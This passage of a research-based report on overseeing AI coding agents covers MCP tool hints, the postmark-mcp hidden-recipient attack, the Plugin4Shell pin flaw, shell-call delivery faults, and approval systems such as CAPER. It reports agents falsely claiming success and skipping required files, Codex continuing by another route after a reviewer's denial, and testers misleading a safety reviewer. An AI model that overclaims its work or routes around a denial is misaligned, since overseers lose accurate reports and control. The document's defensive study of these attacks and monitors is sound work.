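| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with anything outside a closed domain? | Yes |

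Based on these hints, a harness might run a read-only tool without asking the user, show a warning before a destructive one, retry a repeatable call after a failure, and check the output of an open-world tool for planted instructions. The open-world hint is the vaguest, because "outside" might mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's computer, depending on where the server runs.

The server's author writes a tool's hints, and can mark the tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires a harness to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

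Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said while reviewing the original proposal that the information would be very useful if a harness could trust it, but wondered what a harness could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that harnesses should ignore all hints from untrusted servers, even the display title. As a compromise, the protocol lets each harness decide how much weight to give a hint, based on the information it has about the server.

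The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. A tool without hints already counts as dangerous in all four respects, so a hint can only repeat that assumption or relax it, and the overseer has no reason to relax it on a stranger's word. Hints from strangers would be useful only in a harness that ignores the defaults, where a hint that a tool is destructive would at least add a warning. The maintainers report that harnesses vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

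A company that runs its own servers can reasonably let its agents call tools that its own staff have marked as read-only. However, the maintainers observe that most harnesses don't distinguish between such a server and a random one from the internet, because they treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it. A user who installs an unknown server to try it out may therefore have vouched for hints they don't know exist. When the maintainers wrote, no harness displayed the hints in its approval prompts.

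Many authors don't supply hints. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the registry's npm packages. Of the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers that started, 1,626 (58.8%) had no hints. In an earlier, hand-picked set of well-known servers the figure was 41.5%, so studies of popular servers understate how often hints are missing. But the random sample covers only servers that run locally from npm, about 31% of the registry, and that start without credentials.

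Of the servers with at least one tool, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had none on any. A missing hint therefore reflects the author's habits and provides no information about the tool itself. A harness that follows the defaults has to treat a harmless lookup on one of those 122 servers as if it might destroy data, so the overseer gets the same question for a lookup as for a deletion.

Hints describe one tool at a time, so even accurate ones can miss a danger that comes from a combination of tools. The maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Researchers demonstrated it with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. A tool that searches email can be safe or dangerous depending on which other tools the agent has in that session.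 Several proposed hints would let a harness recognize such combinations, but the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that data can't leave.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark, which delivers email for other companies' applications, published the code of its official MCP server on GitHub but had not released it on npm. In September 2025 someone else released it there under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. The security company Koi reported that the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which put a hidden recipient on every email the tool sent.

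The agent's request could have been normal. It supplied a recipient, a subject and a message, and an approval prompt could have shown all three correctly. The server then added the hidden address. The email reached its intended recipient, so the agent had no failure to report. In Shi and colleagues' terms, the tool had an undeclared effect of the data-leakage type.

Accurate hints would have made no difference, because any tool that sends email changes things and deals with the outside world, and an honest author would mark it that way too. A log of network connections might not have helped much either, because a hidden copy goes through the same mail service as the original. The mail service's records would show the extra recipient, and Koi advised users to look for it in their email logs.

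Koi noticed the attack because its automated monitoring flagged a change in behavior between two versions. It contacted the developer, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new downloads, but the package kept copying mail wherever it was already installed. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of malicious packages, dates from 26 September.

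The size of the theft is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organizations used the package and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. These numbers rest on 1,500 downloads a week, but The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total. The Hacker News also dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which leaves only two days for the package to become part of developers' daily work, as Koi says it had. The fifteen good versions therefore look like a quick way to build up a version history rather than a sign of long, legitimate use.

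The best chance to stop this attack came before the first call. Postmark lists its official tools in its documentation and advises users to avoid any package that uses its name but isn't listed there. An overseer who checked Postmark's site before approving the installation would have found no npm package listed. Reading the code at that point might not have helped, because the early versions contained no malicious code.

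### Plugins that didn't match their pins

Staying on version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden recipient. Coding agents have their own pinning system for plugins, which are bundles that can include written instructions, scripts, hooks and MCP servers. Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin gets all the user's permissions, and that the user approves the installation once without approving each part. A script in a plugin may call an MCP server the user has never heard of.

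A marketplace, or catalog of plugins, can pin each plugin to a Git commit by its 40-character hash. Someone reviews the code at that commit, and every user should then receive exactly that code. In AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, three researchers at a security company reported that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't enforce this. All four requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked what Git returned.

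Git can look up code by name as well as by hash. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could set up a name that made Git deliver code other than the pinned version. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned version. The marketplace's entry would still be correct, and the reviewer would have done nothing wrong.

AIR's phrase "zero-click" can obscure the fact that an attacker needed control of the repository. AIR's earlier research suggests that this isn't a high barrier. It reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, a simpler kind of agent add-on, which affected 134,000 agents. The phrase does fit the victim's side. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. New code could therefore replace a plugin that a user had installed months earlier,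 and no overseer would be asked to approve it.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the remedy as one line of code that compares what is on the disk with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR points out that this check has to be in the agent, because the agent turns the pin into files. A marketplace can make the attack harder by restricting which hosting sites it accepts, but that doesn't help with the variant that affected Gemini CLI.

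The four companies responded differently. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fix | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Released in June; the release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The public list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to later branch changes |
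| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

Copilot users thus had a written assurance about pinning, but the program didn't do what it said. Users of the other agents had few ways to learn of the problem before AIR published it. Anthropic had fixed Claude Code three months earlier without a public notice, and on 18 September the flaw still had no CVE number, the identifier that many companies' security software uses to find outdated programs. A team that decides when to update by reading release notes or following CVE numbers could have stayed on a vulnerable version all summer. For this flaw, the overseer needs to check the agent's version, because the plugin's pin looks the same whether or not the agent verifies it.

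## Checking that a call arrives as the agent wrote it

An approval prompt shows a command as the agent wrote it. Several pieces of software then pass that text along before the program starts, and any of them can change it by accident. Ordinary characters such as quotation marks and backslashes can cause this, even without an attacker or a misleading tool description.

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls that agents had made during developers' normal work on Windows, and found that about one in forty did not arrive as the agent wrote it.

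### Five hops and a definition

A command passes through five *hops*. At each one, a piece of software writes the call out and the next piece reads it:

1. **Tool serialization:** the harness packs the call's arguments into data that it can pass on.
2. **Host wrapper:** the harness adds its own text around the command and starts a shell with the result.
3. **Shell parse:** the shell splits the text into commands and arguments.
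4. **Process interface:** the operating system hands the arguments to the program.
5. **Target parser:** the program works out what its arguments mean.

Let *a* be the action that the agent's call denotes under the rules of the tool. If the tool's description names Bash, for example, Bash's rules apply. For a command, the action includes the program, its arguments in order, the working folder and any input. Let *rᵢ* be the action that the software at hop *i* reads from what it received. The path has *intent-execution correspondence* if *rᵢ* = *a* at every hop. If not, the first hop where they differ is the *first divergence*:

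FD = min { *i* | *rᵢ* ≠ *a* }

"Intent" here means the text that the agent wrote, even if the user wanted something else. If an agent asks to delete the wrong folder and the machine deletes it, the correspondence is perfect. It is also perfect if an agent asked for axios on the night of the compromise and got the malicious release. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets a much broader standard. It requires execution to reflect the user's goal and counts malicious tools and planted instructions as violations. Yang and colleagues chose the narrow meaning so that they could separate delivery faults from the model's own mistakes. An overseer who checks correspondence therefore learns only whether the machine ran the call as approved.

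### Four ways a call changes

| Change | What the agent wrote | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes consumed | `console.log("test")` | `console.log(test)` |
| Text reinterpreted | `%PATH%`, meant literally | The computer's list of program folders |
| Text cut | A command of several lines | The first line |
| Arguments dropped or split | An empty value, then a file name | The file name alone |

In the first example, the agent wanted to print the word "test". Without the quotes, JavaScript looks for a variable called "test" instead.

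Several of these changes come from the way Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version built into Windows, starts other programs. Microsoft's *about_Parsing* explains that PowerShell works out the separate arguments, then joins them with spaces into one string. The receiving program splits the string again and may split it in different places. PowerShell 7.3 preserves embedded quotes and empty arguments, but on Windows it keeps the old behavior by default for some kinds of program, including batch files.

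Git Bash, which Claude Code uses on Windows, cuts off a quoted argument after 8,186 characters. It also turns pairs of backslashes into single ones, which can alter a search pattern or a file path because code often uses a pair to represent one literal backslash. The study puts both changes in the same category.

### Observing a call without running it

A transcript contains the text the agent sent and the result that came back, but not what each program or machine along the way received. Rerunning old commands to find out would be dangerous, since some of them deleted files or published code.

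Yang and colleagues use what they call a *witness*. They start the shell exactly as the harness would, but replace the part that would execute the command with a small program that reports the text it received. For the process interface, they replace the target program with one that lists its arguments.

They then run the text that the agent sent and the text that arrived through the receiving program's own parser, and compare the resulting actions. Comparing the texts directly would raise false alarms, because different texts can have the same meaning. In Bash, for instance, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` both denote a single backslash between two letters. In a sample of 115 pairs that two people had labelled, the parser method matched the labels every time. Text comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs where the action was the same.

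### How often calls changed

The recordings come from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company used Claude Code and Codex on Windows over eleven weeks. Yang and colleagues focused on *exposed* calls, those whose text contains something that a hop might change. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a block of multi-line text or a backslash pair, or is at least 1,000 characters long. A PowerShell call is exposed if it gives another program an argument that is empty or contains a quote, backslash or space.

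| Calls | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded shell calls | 1,199 of 47,828 | 2.5% |
| Exposed calls | 1,199 of 11,982 | 10.0% |
| Exposed calls through Claude Code's Bash tool | 902 of 7,491 | 12.0% |
| Exposed calls through PowerShell | 297 of 4,491 | 6.6% |

The 12.0% given first in the study's summary is a rate among risky calls. The 2.5% is the better starting point for an overseer who wants to know what share of all approvals this affects.

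That figure is somewhat too low for this company. The replay used the shortest text that Claude Code wraps around a command, but some real sessions had longer wrappers, which left less room for the command before the cut. At least 231 calls that passed the replay had failed in their original sessions for this reason. Adding them brings the share to about 3%.

This rate may be far too high for other teams. Two developers from outside the company contributed 1,921 Windows calls, and only seven of them (0.4%) changed. Agents that write a lot of code inside shell commands will run into the problem more often than agents that mostly run tests.

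Before the researchers installed their repair, 663 calls ran with merged backslashes, and 535 of them (80.7%) returned no error flag or message about syntax or quoting. The study counts any difference in the action, however small, so 80.7% is not the share of calls that did damage. But the overseer of any of those 535 calls would have seen the right command in the prompt and no error afterwards.

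On Linux, harnesses that passed the whole command to the shell as a single argument, as Claude Code and Codex do, delivered every call intact. The tests covered 1,779 calls from four harnesses, 4,012 from nine developers and 161,214 from the outside developers' Codex sessions.

Other harnesses process the command before it runs, which can change it on Linux too. Terminus-2 types commands into an interactive Bash session as a person would, so an exclamation mark can make Bash insert an earlier command, and a tab can make it complete a word. Of 245 batches of keystrokes containing such characters, 186 changed. All ten harnesses in the study changed a call on at least one operating system.

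A Linux command can also change if the agent sends it on to another machine, because a second shell then reads it. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 tasks, most of them built around awkward characters. It took commands that models had written for direct execution and replayed them unchanged through one extra parser. Success fell by 55 to 73 percentage points. The clean Linux results therefore give little assurance for some agents, which routinely send commands to remote machines or containers.

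MCP servers add more steps where a call can change, and ten of the 22 in the study altered a call. When asked about a table whose name needed quotation marks, one database server described a table that didn't exist. Every server that changed a test value reported success, and none of the tool descriptions mentioned the change, which is also a small example of the mismatch between descriptions and code.

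### Who gets the blame when a call fails

Among the recorded calls, 426 failed because Bash or Python couldn't parse the text. In 306 of these, the agent sent a valid command and a hop broke it, though an overseer reading the error would naturally conclude that the agent had written bad code. The agent made the mistake in only 84. In the other 36, the command started another interpreter and failed there.

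The agent gets the same misleading error. In one experiment, 13 models wrote a correct command to test a file called `test_app (v2) & more.py`. A harness then started PowerShell in a way that removed the quotes, and PowerShell reported an error about the ampersand. The models then tried to fix their commands, which had been correct. In the company's sessions, agents recovered from 162 of the 306 failures by retrying, gave up on 30 after further attempts, and never retried the other 114.

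Language models that review transcripts are bad at telling whether the path caused a failure. Yang and colleagues tested a published method for assigning blame on 102 failures whose cause two people had agreed on. The path had caused 56 of them. When the judge read each transcript as a whole, it blamed the agent's model for 97 of the 102. Two variants that read the transcript in stages blamed the path for about half of the 56 failures it had caused, but also for 20 of the 46 it hadn't, which is close to guessing. The witness method correctly identified 54 of the 56 and wrongly blamed the path once.

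The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an old model, and a stronger one might detect clues such as an error on a line beyond the end of the command. But even a stronger model couldn't read what the hop had received, because the transcript doesn't contain it. The researchers also picked the 102 failures to cover each kind of cause, so the figure of 306 out of 426 is a better guide to how often the path caused the failure.

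People can make the same mistake. According to *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), users often ask for safeguards in the harness, while its developers may blame the model. An overseer who sees an agent fail repeatedly on quotes or long commands should test the harness before switching models or rewriting the agent's instructions.

### When the agent reports success anyway

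Yang and colleagues also found that, on tasks designed to trigger altered calls, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%) as completed. Many of these runs failed for reasons unrelated to call delivery. The percentage also excludes successful runs, so it isn't the chance that a given report of completion is false.

In one experiment, thirteen models each had three attempts to commit a change to Git with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but launching it removed the quotation marks. Only one of the 39 runs produced the intended message, and 19 ended with the agent claiming success. Reading the message back from Git would have exposed the error.

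False reports are also common when calls have not been altered. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Some of these claims are minor, such as a wrong count of files. In a separate set of 339 claims, most of which agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

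An agent can do real work and still make a false claim about it. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was run on the previous version, and the new one hadn't started. An overseer who asked only whether a health check had passed would have missed the false claim.

An agent can also skip work without saying so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Lack of time rarely explains skipped work in long programming tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. The two Claude models in that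 benchmark disclosed shortcomings in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%.

An agent's report of failure deserves more trust than a report of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has little to gain from inventing a failure. An overseer with limited time can mostly accept such admissions and focus on checking claims of success.

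Software can do part of that checking. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the transcript. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

However, a detector that works from the transcript misses the same errors as the judges. If a hop silently changes a call, the transcript contains a correct command and a normal result, so the agent may honestly report success. The exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, is also unreliable. In QuoteBench, 23% to 47% of failed runs returned the code for success. Inspecting the result itself, such as the bytes in the file or the message on the commit, settles whether the call worked. A system record can also help if it includes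 the arguments the program received.

### Delivering the call or refusing it

Adding more escaping, the usual fix for quoting problems, often just means the call is changed at the next hop instead, because that hop parses the extra characters too. When Yang, Li and colleagues deliberately introduced faults that altered 30 calls, adding quotes to every argument restored three of them.

Their repair, INTACT, sends the call through a channel that the hop identified by the witness doesn't parse. For Claude Code on Windows, it puts the command in a file and has Bash read the file, so Git Bash has no long argument to cut. Where no such channel exists, as between PowerShell 5.1 and the programs it starts, INTACT writes each argument by the receiving program's rules. If neither method works, it refuses the call and reports to the agent what did not run. It does this for multi-line commands sent to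 the older Windows command shell, which can't take them. INTACT restored 17 of the 30 altered calls and refused the other 13.

The researchers replayed the agents' recorded actions from failed runs in their benchmark, repairing only the faulty hops. Of 173 failures that involved a changed call, 137 (79.2%) then passed. Most of the rest also had a problem that repairing delivery couldn't fix, such as a wrong action by the agent. As a control, the researchers applied the repair to 187 failures without a changed call, and none passed.

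The control result is strong evidence that the repair acts on delivery alone. The 79.2% applies to tasks written to trigger these faults, so a team whose agents fail mostly for other reasons would gain much less. The researchers have put INTACT into a commercial desktop agent, which gives them a stake in its success. In the company's own sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 calls, of which 227 would otherwise have changed. None of the rerouted calls that ran changed, and the typical delay was four milliseconds. The researchers have published a version for Claude Code, so others can check the claims.

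One repair may not be enough, because a change to the call at an early hop can hide another change at a later hop. With one way of starting PowerShell, repairing the wrapper alone fixed 31 of 69 failures, repairing the process interface alone fixed none, and repairing both fixed all 69. After fixing one fault, a team therefore needs to test the whole path again.

The two research groups disagree somewhat about whether the agent can solve the problem itself. Yang, Li and colleagues gave their models a description of the path, and one model's score fell from 50 tasks to 36. Li and colleagues told models in one sentence that an extra parser would read their command, and six of eight configurations regained 30 to 61 percentage points. The QuoteBench tests included much stronger models, which probably explains most of the difference. But an agent can allow only for a parser it knows about, and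 a harness seldom includes a description of its wrapper.

Anthropic has since fixed part of the problem. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the notes for version 2.1.335, first seen on 3 December. On Pro and Max plans, long Bash commands on Windows now "arrive whole, or are refused with a message", as the researchers recommend. The notes don't mention merged backslashes, which changed commands silently, while cut commands had at least produced errors.

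A team can test its setup by having the agent pass harmless values to a program that prints its arguments. The values should include quotes, paired backslashes, a line break, an empty argument and a very long one.

A repair also changes what security software can inspect. If a harness puts a command in a file, a tool that monitors command lines may capture only an instruction to read that file. The Claude Code notes describe an administrator's setting that keeps Bash commands in one argument for such tools, with the warning that long commands may then fail. In INTACT's version for Claude Code, the permission rules still apply to the agent's original text. Before installing such a repair, a team should check which version of the command its allowlist and monitoring will use.

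## Approving a call by its text or by its consequences

Even if a command reaches the program exactly as the agent wrote it, a person or a system must decide whether to allow it. Most approval systems decide based on the command's text. A newer kind first runs the command in an environment it can restore, then decides based on what happened.

### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

Checking a command against an allowlist is almost instant, and the check is usually right for commands that only display information in the user's own project. But a pattern still matches after the files the command relies on have changed, as with the standing approval for `npm test`.

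The protection also depends on how narrow the patterns are, and many users write very broad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so allowing it comes close to allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. Claude Code suspends such rules while its classifier is on, but Anthropic's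 *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that any list of them "will inevitably be incomplete".

A blocklist instead refuses commands that match a dangerous pattern. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, drew such patterns from past attacks. One rule blocks feeding a downloaded script straight into a shell, which resembles the 2021 compromise of Codecov, a service that measures test coverage. Another blocks writing to places from which Linux starts programs automatically, and cites the backdoor in the compression library xz-utils. A third blocks pointing Git to a different hooks folder. In Claude Code and Cursor, these checks run before each shell command. They are ordinary code, so the same command always gets the same result, whatever the agent argues.

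Madatha tested the rules on 20 sample strings, and they caught all 20. But Madatha had built the strings to match the rules, and stresses that the result does not show how well the rules work in the field. The rules cover only documented attacks, and each new variant needs a new pattern. On the night of the compromise, the text `npm install axios` would have matched none of them. The Git rule would also block the ordinary setup step that many teams use to share their hooks.

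Researchers have repeatedly found that checks on command text are incomplete. A short blocklist is still useful for catching simple mistakes, such as an agent requesting a destructive command in its usual form.

### What people do with approval prompts

A person approving a call can consider things that no pattern covers, such as whether the command makes sense for the task, and can open a script before answering. Approval prompts seldom help with this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of those in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to files. Some reports fell into both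 groups.

*Approval fatigue* is the habit of accepting permission prompts without examining them after seeing too many. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and its August update gives 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of them.

The same update describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

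The 13.6% may be too low for ordinary use, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at a work computer, and because Anthropic was about to make the classifier its default. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, since the setting was equally artificial at the start. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so having them review those commands would have added little.

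Surveys of developers are consistent with the experiment. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care in reading code doesn't reliably carry over to approval prompts. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each developer used agents.

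In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Both surveys rely on self-reports, so people are probably less careful than they say.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them block more unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Its members saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who were asked about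 every action, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, 133 had a person's approval. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

People reject more of an agent's proposals when they have something more meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also found that developers who inspected the exact changes to code were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and reading secrets. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people would pay more attention to a prompt showing a concrete change than to one showing a command.

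### Models that classify commands

A classifier can judge whether a command fits the user's request, which a pattern can't do, and it doesn't tire as a human reviewer might. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also withholds the results of earlier calls because they could contain planted instructions.

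A classifier that sees an agent's tool calls but not their results can judge a script that the agent writes and then runs, because the script's text is in the calls. If the script came with the project, the classifier sees only its name, even when the agent has just printed the whole file, because the printed text is the result of a call. The classifier therefore can't judge the contents of install scripts, build files and test settings that other people wrote.

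The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no first pass that leans toward blocking, then a slower second pass that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and both together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the two passes together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, doesn't authorize overwriting the repository's history.

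Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to harden the classifier, whose miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also re-graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so their habits or tasks may explain part of the difference.

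OpenAI's reviewer for Codex judges only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex continued by another route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The developers caution that their own testers misled it into approving commands, and that it never reviews actions inside the sandbox. A build script that deletes the project's source code would usually stay inside the sandbox, so the reviewer would not check it.

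Anthropic has begun to give its classifier facts about the machine in addition to the command's text. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git, the classifier now receives the repository's current status. It also checks whether the destination of a `git push` is public or private. Both checks show the state a command would act on, but they don't show what the command does.

### How CAPER decides after running the command

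*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, a system that observes a call's effects. The paper's opening example is a request to remove build products and recompile, for which an agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and the Git history, because that project's build file defines "clean" differently.

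Let *h* be the conversation, including the user's task, *a* the command and *s* the state of the workspace. An approver that works from text computes a decision *D*(*h*, *a*). Both projects present it with the same *h* and *a*, so it has no basis for treating them differently, and either answer is wrong for one of them. CAPER computes *D*(*h*, *a*, *E*(*s*, *a*)), where *E* is a report of what *a* did in *s*. It handles each shell command as follows:

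1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command under system-call tracing, which records a program's requests to the operating system, and holds the output back from the agent.
3. It condenses the trace into an effects report.
4. A separate language model, the approver, receives the conversation, the command and the report, and answers "allow" or "block" with a short reason.
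5. If the answer is "allow", CAPER keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. If it is "block", CAPER discards the changed container, starts a fresh one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

An allowed command therefore runs only once, and the run that the approver judged is the one whose results remain.

A trace typically runs to tens of kilobytes, mostly routine file lookups, so the report has to be short. CAPER keeps lasting file changes, attempted connections and output shown to the user. It lists the process responsible for each and, if data could have flowed out, the files that process had already read. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also records any read of a credential file, even if nothing further happened, but leaves out the secrets. The median report in one set of tests was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the trace.

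In one recorded case, the agent ran a project's dependency-checking script. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to reach outside addresses. The approver blocked it because a dependency check needs neither.

### How CAPER compared with other approvers

The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a development request can lead to harm. Some contain planted instructions, some could lead the agent to make a mistake, and in others the request itself is dangerous given the state of the project. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command in the safe version is always a mistake.

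The researchers compared CAPER with six other systems. CARE applies rules and passes unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to judge safety. Claude Code's auto mode is the classifier described above. YoloFS, from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and blocks nothing. The agent was always GLM-5.3-Flash, and the researchers also ran it without an approver.

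| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
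| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same harness, agent and judging model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Replacing auto mode's built-in classifier with CAPER cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The improvement is much larger on YoloFS-Ext because every task there hides its harm in a misleading tool, which is the weakness CAPER addresses. These figures don't cover auto mode with Anthropic's own model as the classifier.

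In another test, CAPER's approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report and 1.0% with it. When a model instead predicted the effects by reading the files that a command refers to, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly lower than with observation, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Compared with prediction, observing a run helped the approver clear harmless tools but did not reduce harm further.

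The 1.0% understates how often CAPER interferes with harmless work because it counts only blocks of the command that does the requested job. CAPER blocked at least one command in about 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks. Only 102 of the 204 were dangerous, so at least five harmless twins had a command blocked. On SABER, CAPER blocked nearly a quarter of all commands. Agents safely completed 48.6% of the tasks, down from 57.4% without approval, and more runs ended in a refusal or a question to the user.

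Observing an effect also doesn't settle whether the user wanted it, since deleting data can be the whole point of a request. That question was open in most of the misses Anthropic examined. On SABER, 14.3% of data-destruction tasks ended in harm with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. A weaker approver gained little from the evidence. It blocked far fewer twins (4.9%, down from 53.9%), but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

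The choice of agent made a larger difference than any of these systems. Without an approval system, an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, caused harm in 52.7% of the SABER tasks, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Each system ran each task only once, and the researchers corrected what they considered false positives in SABER's automatic judge. CAPER still had the lowest harm rate under the original judge, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the next best system.

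The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, almost all of it spent waiting for the model. The snapshot and related steps added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With about ten approvals per task, the delay adds up to more than half a minute. The total cost per task was $0.019, about three times that of the agent alone, although the same approver without a report would have cost $0.017. These delays and costs are small for an agent that works unattended.

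### Messages, uploads and payments

CAPER relies on being able to restore the earlier state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the system that runs the agent can't restore the earlier state by itself. Sending an email and deleting a file from somebody else's server are examples, since restoring a snapshot of the container undoes neither.

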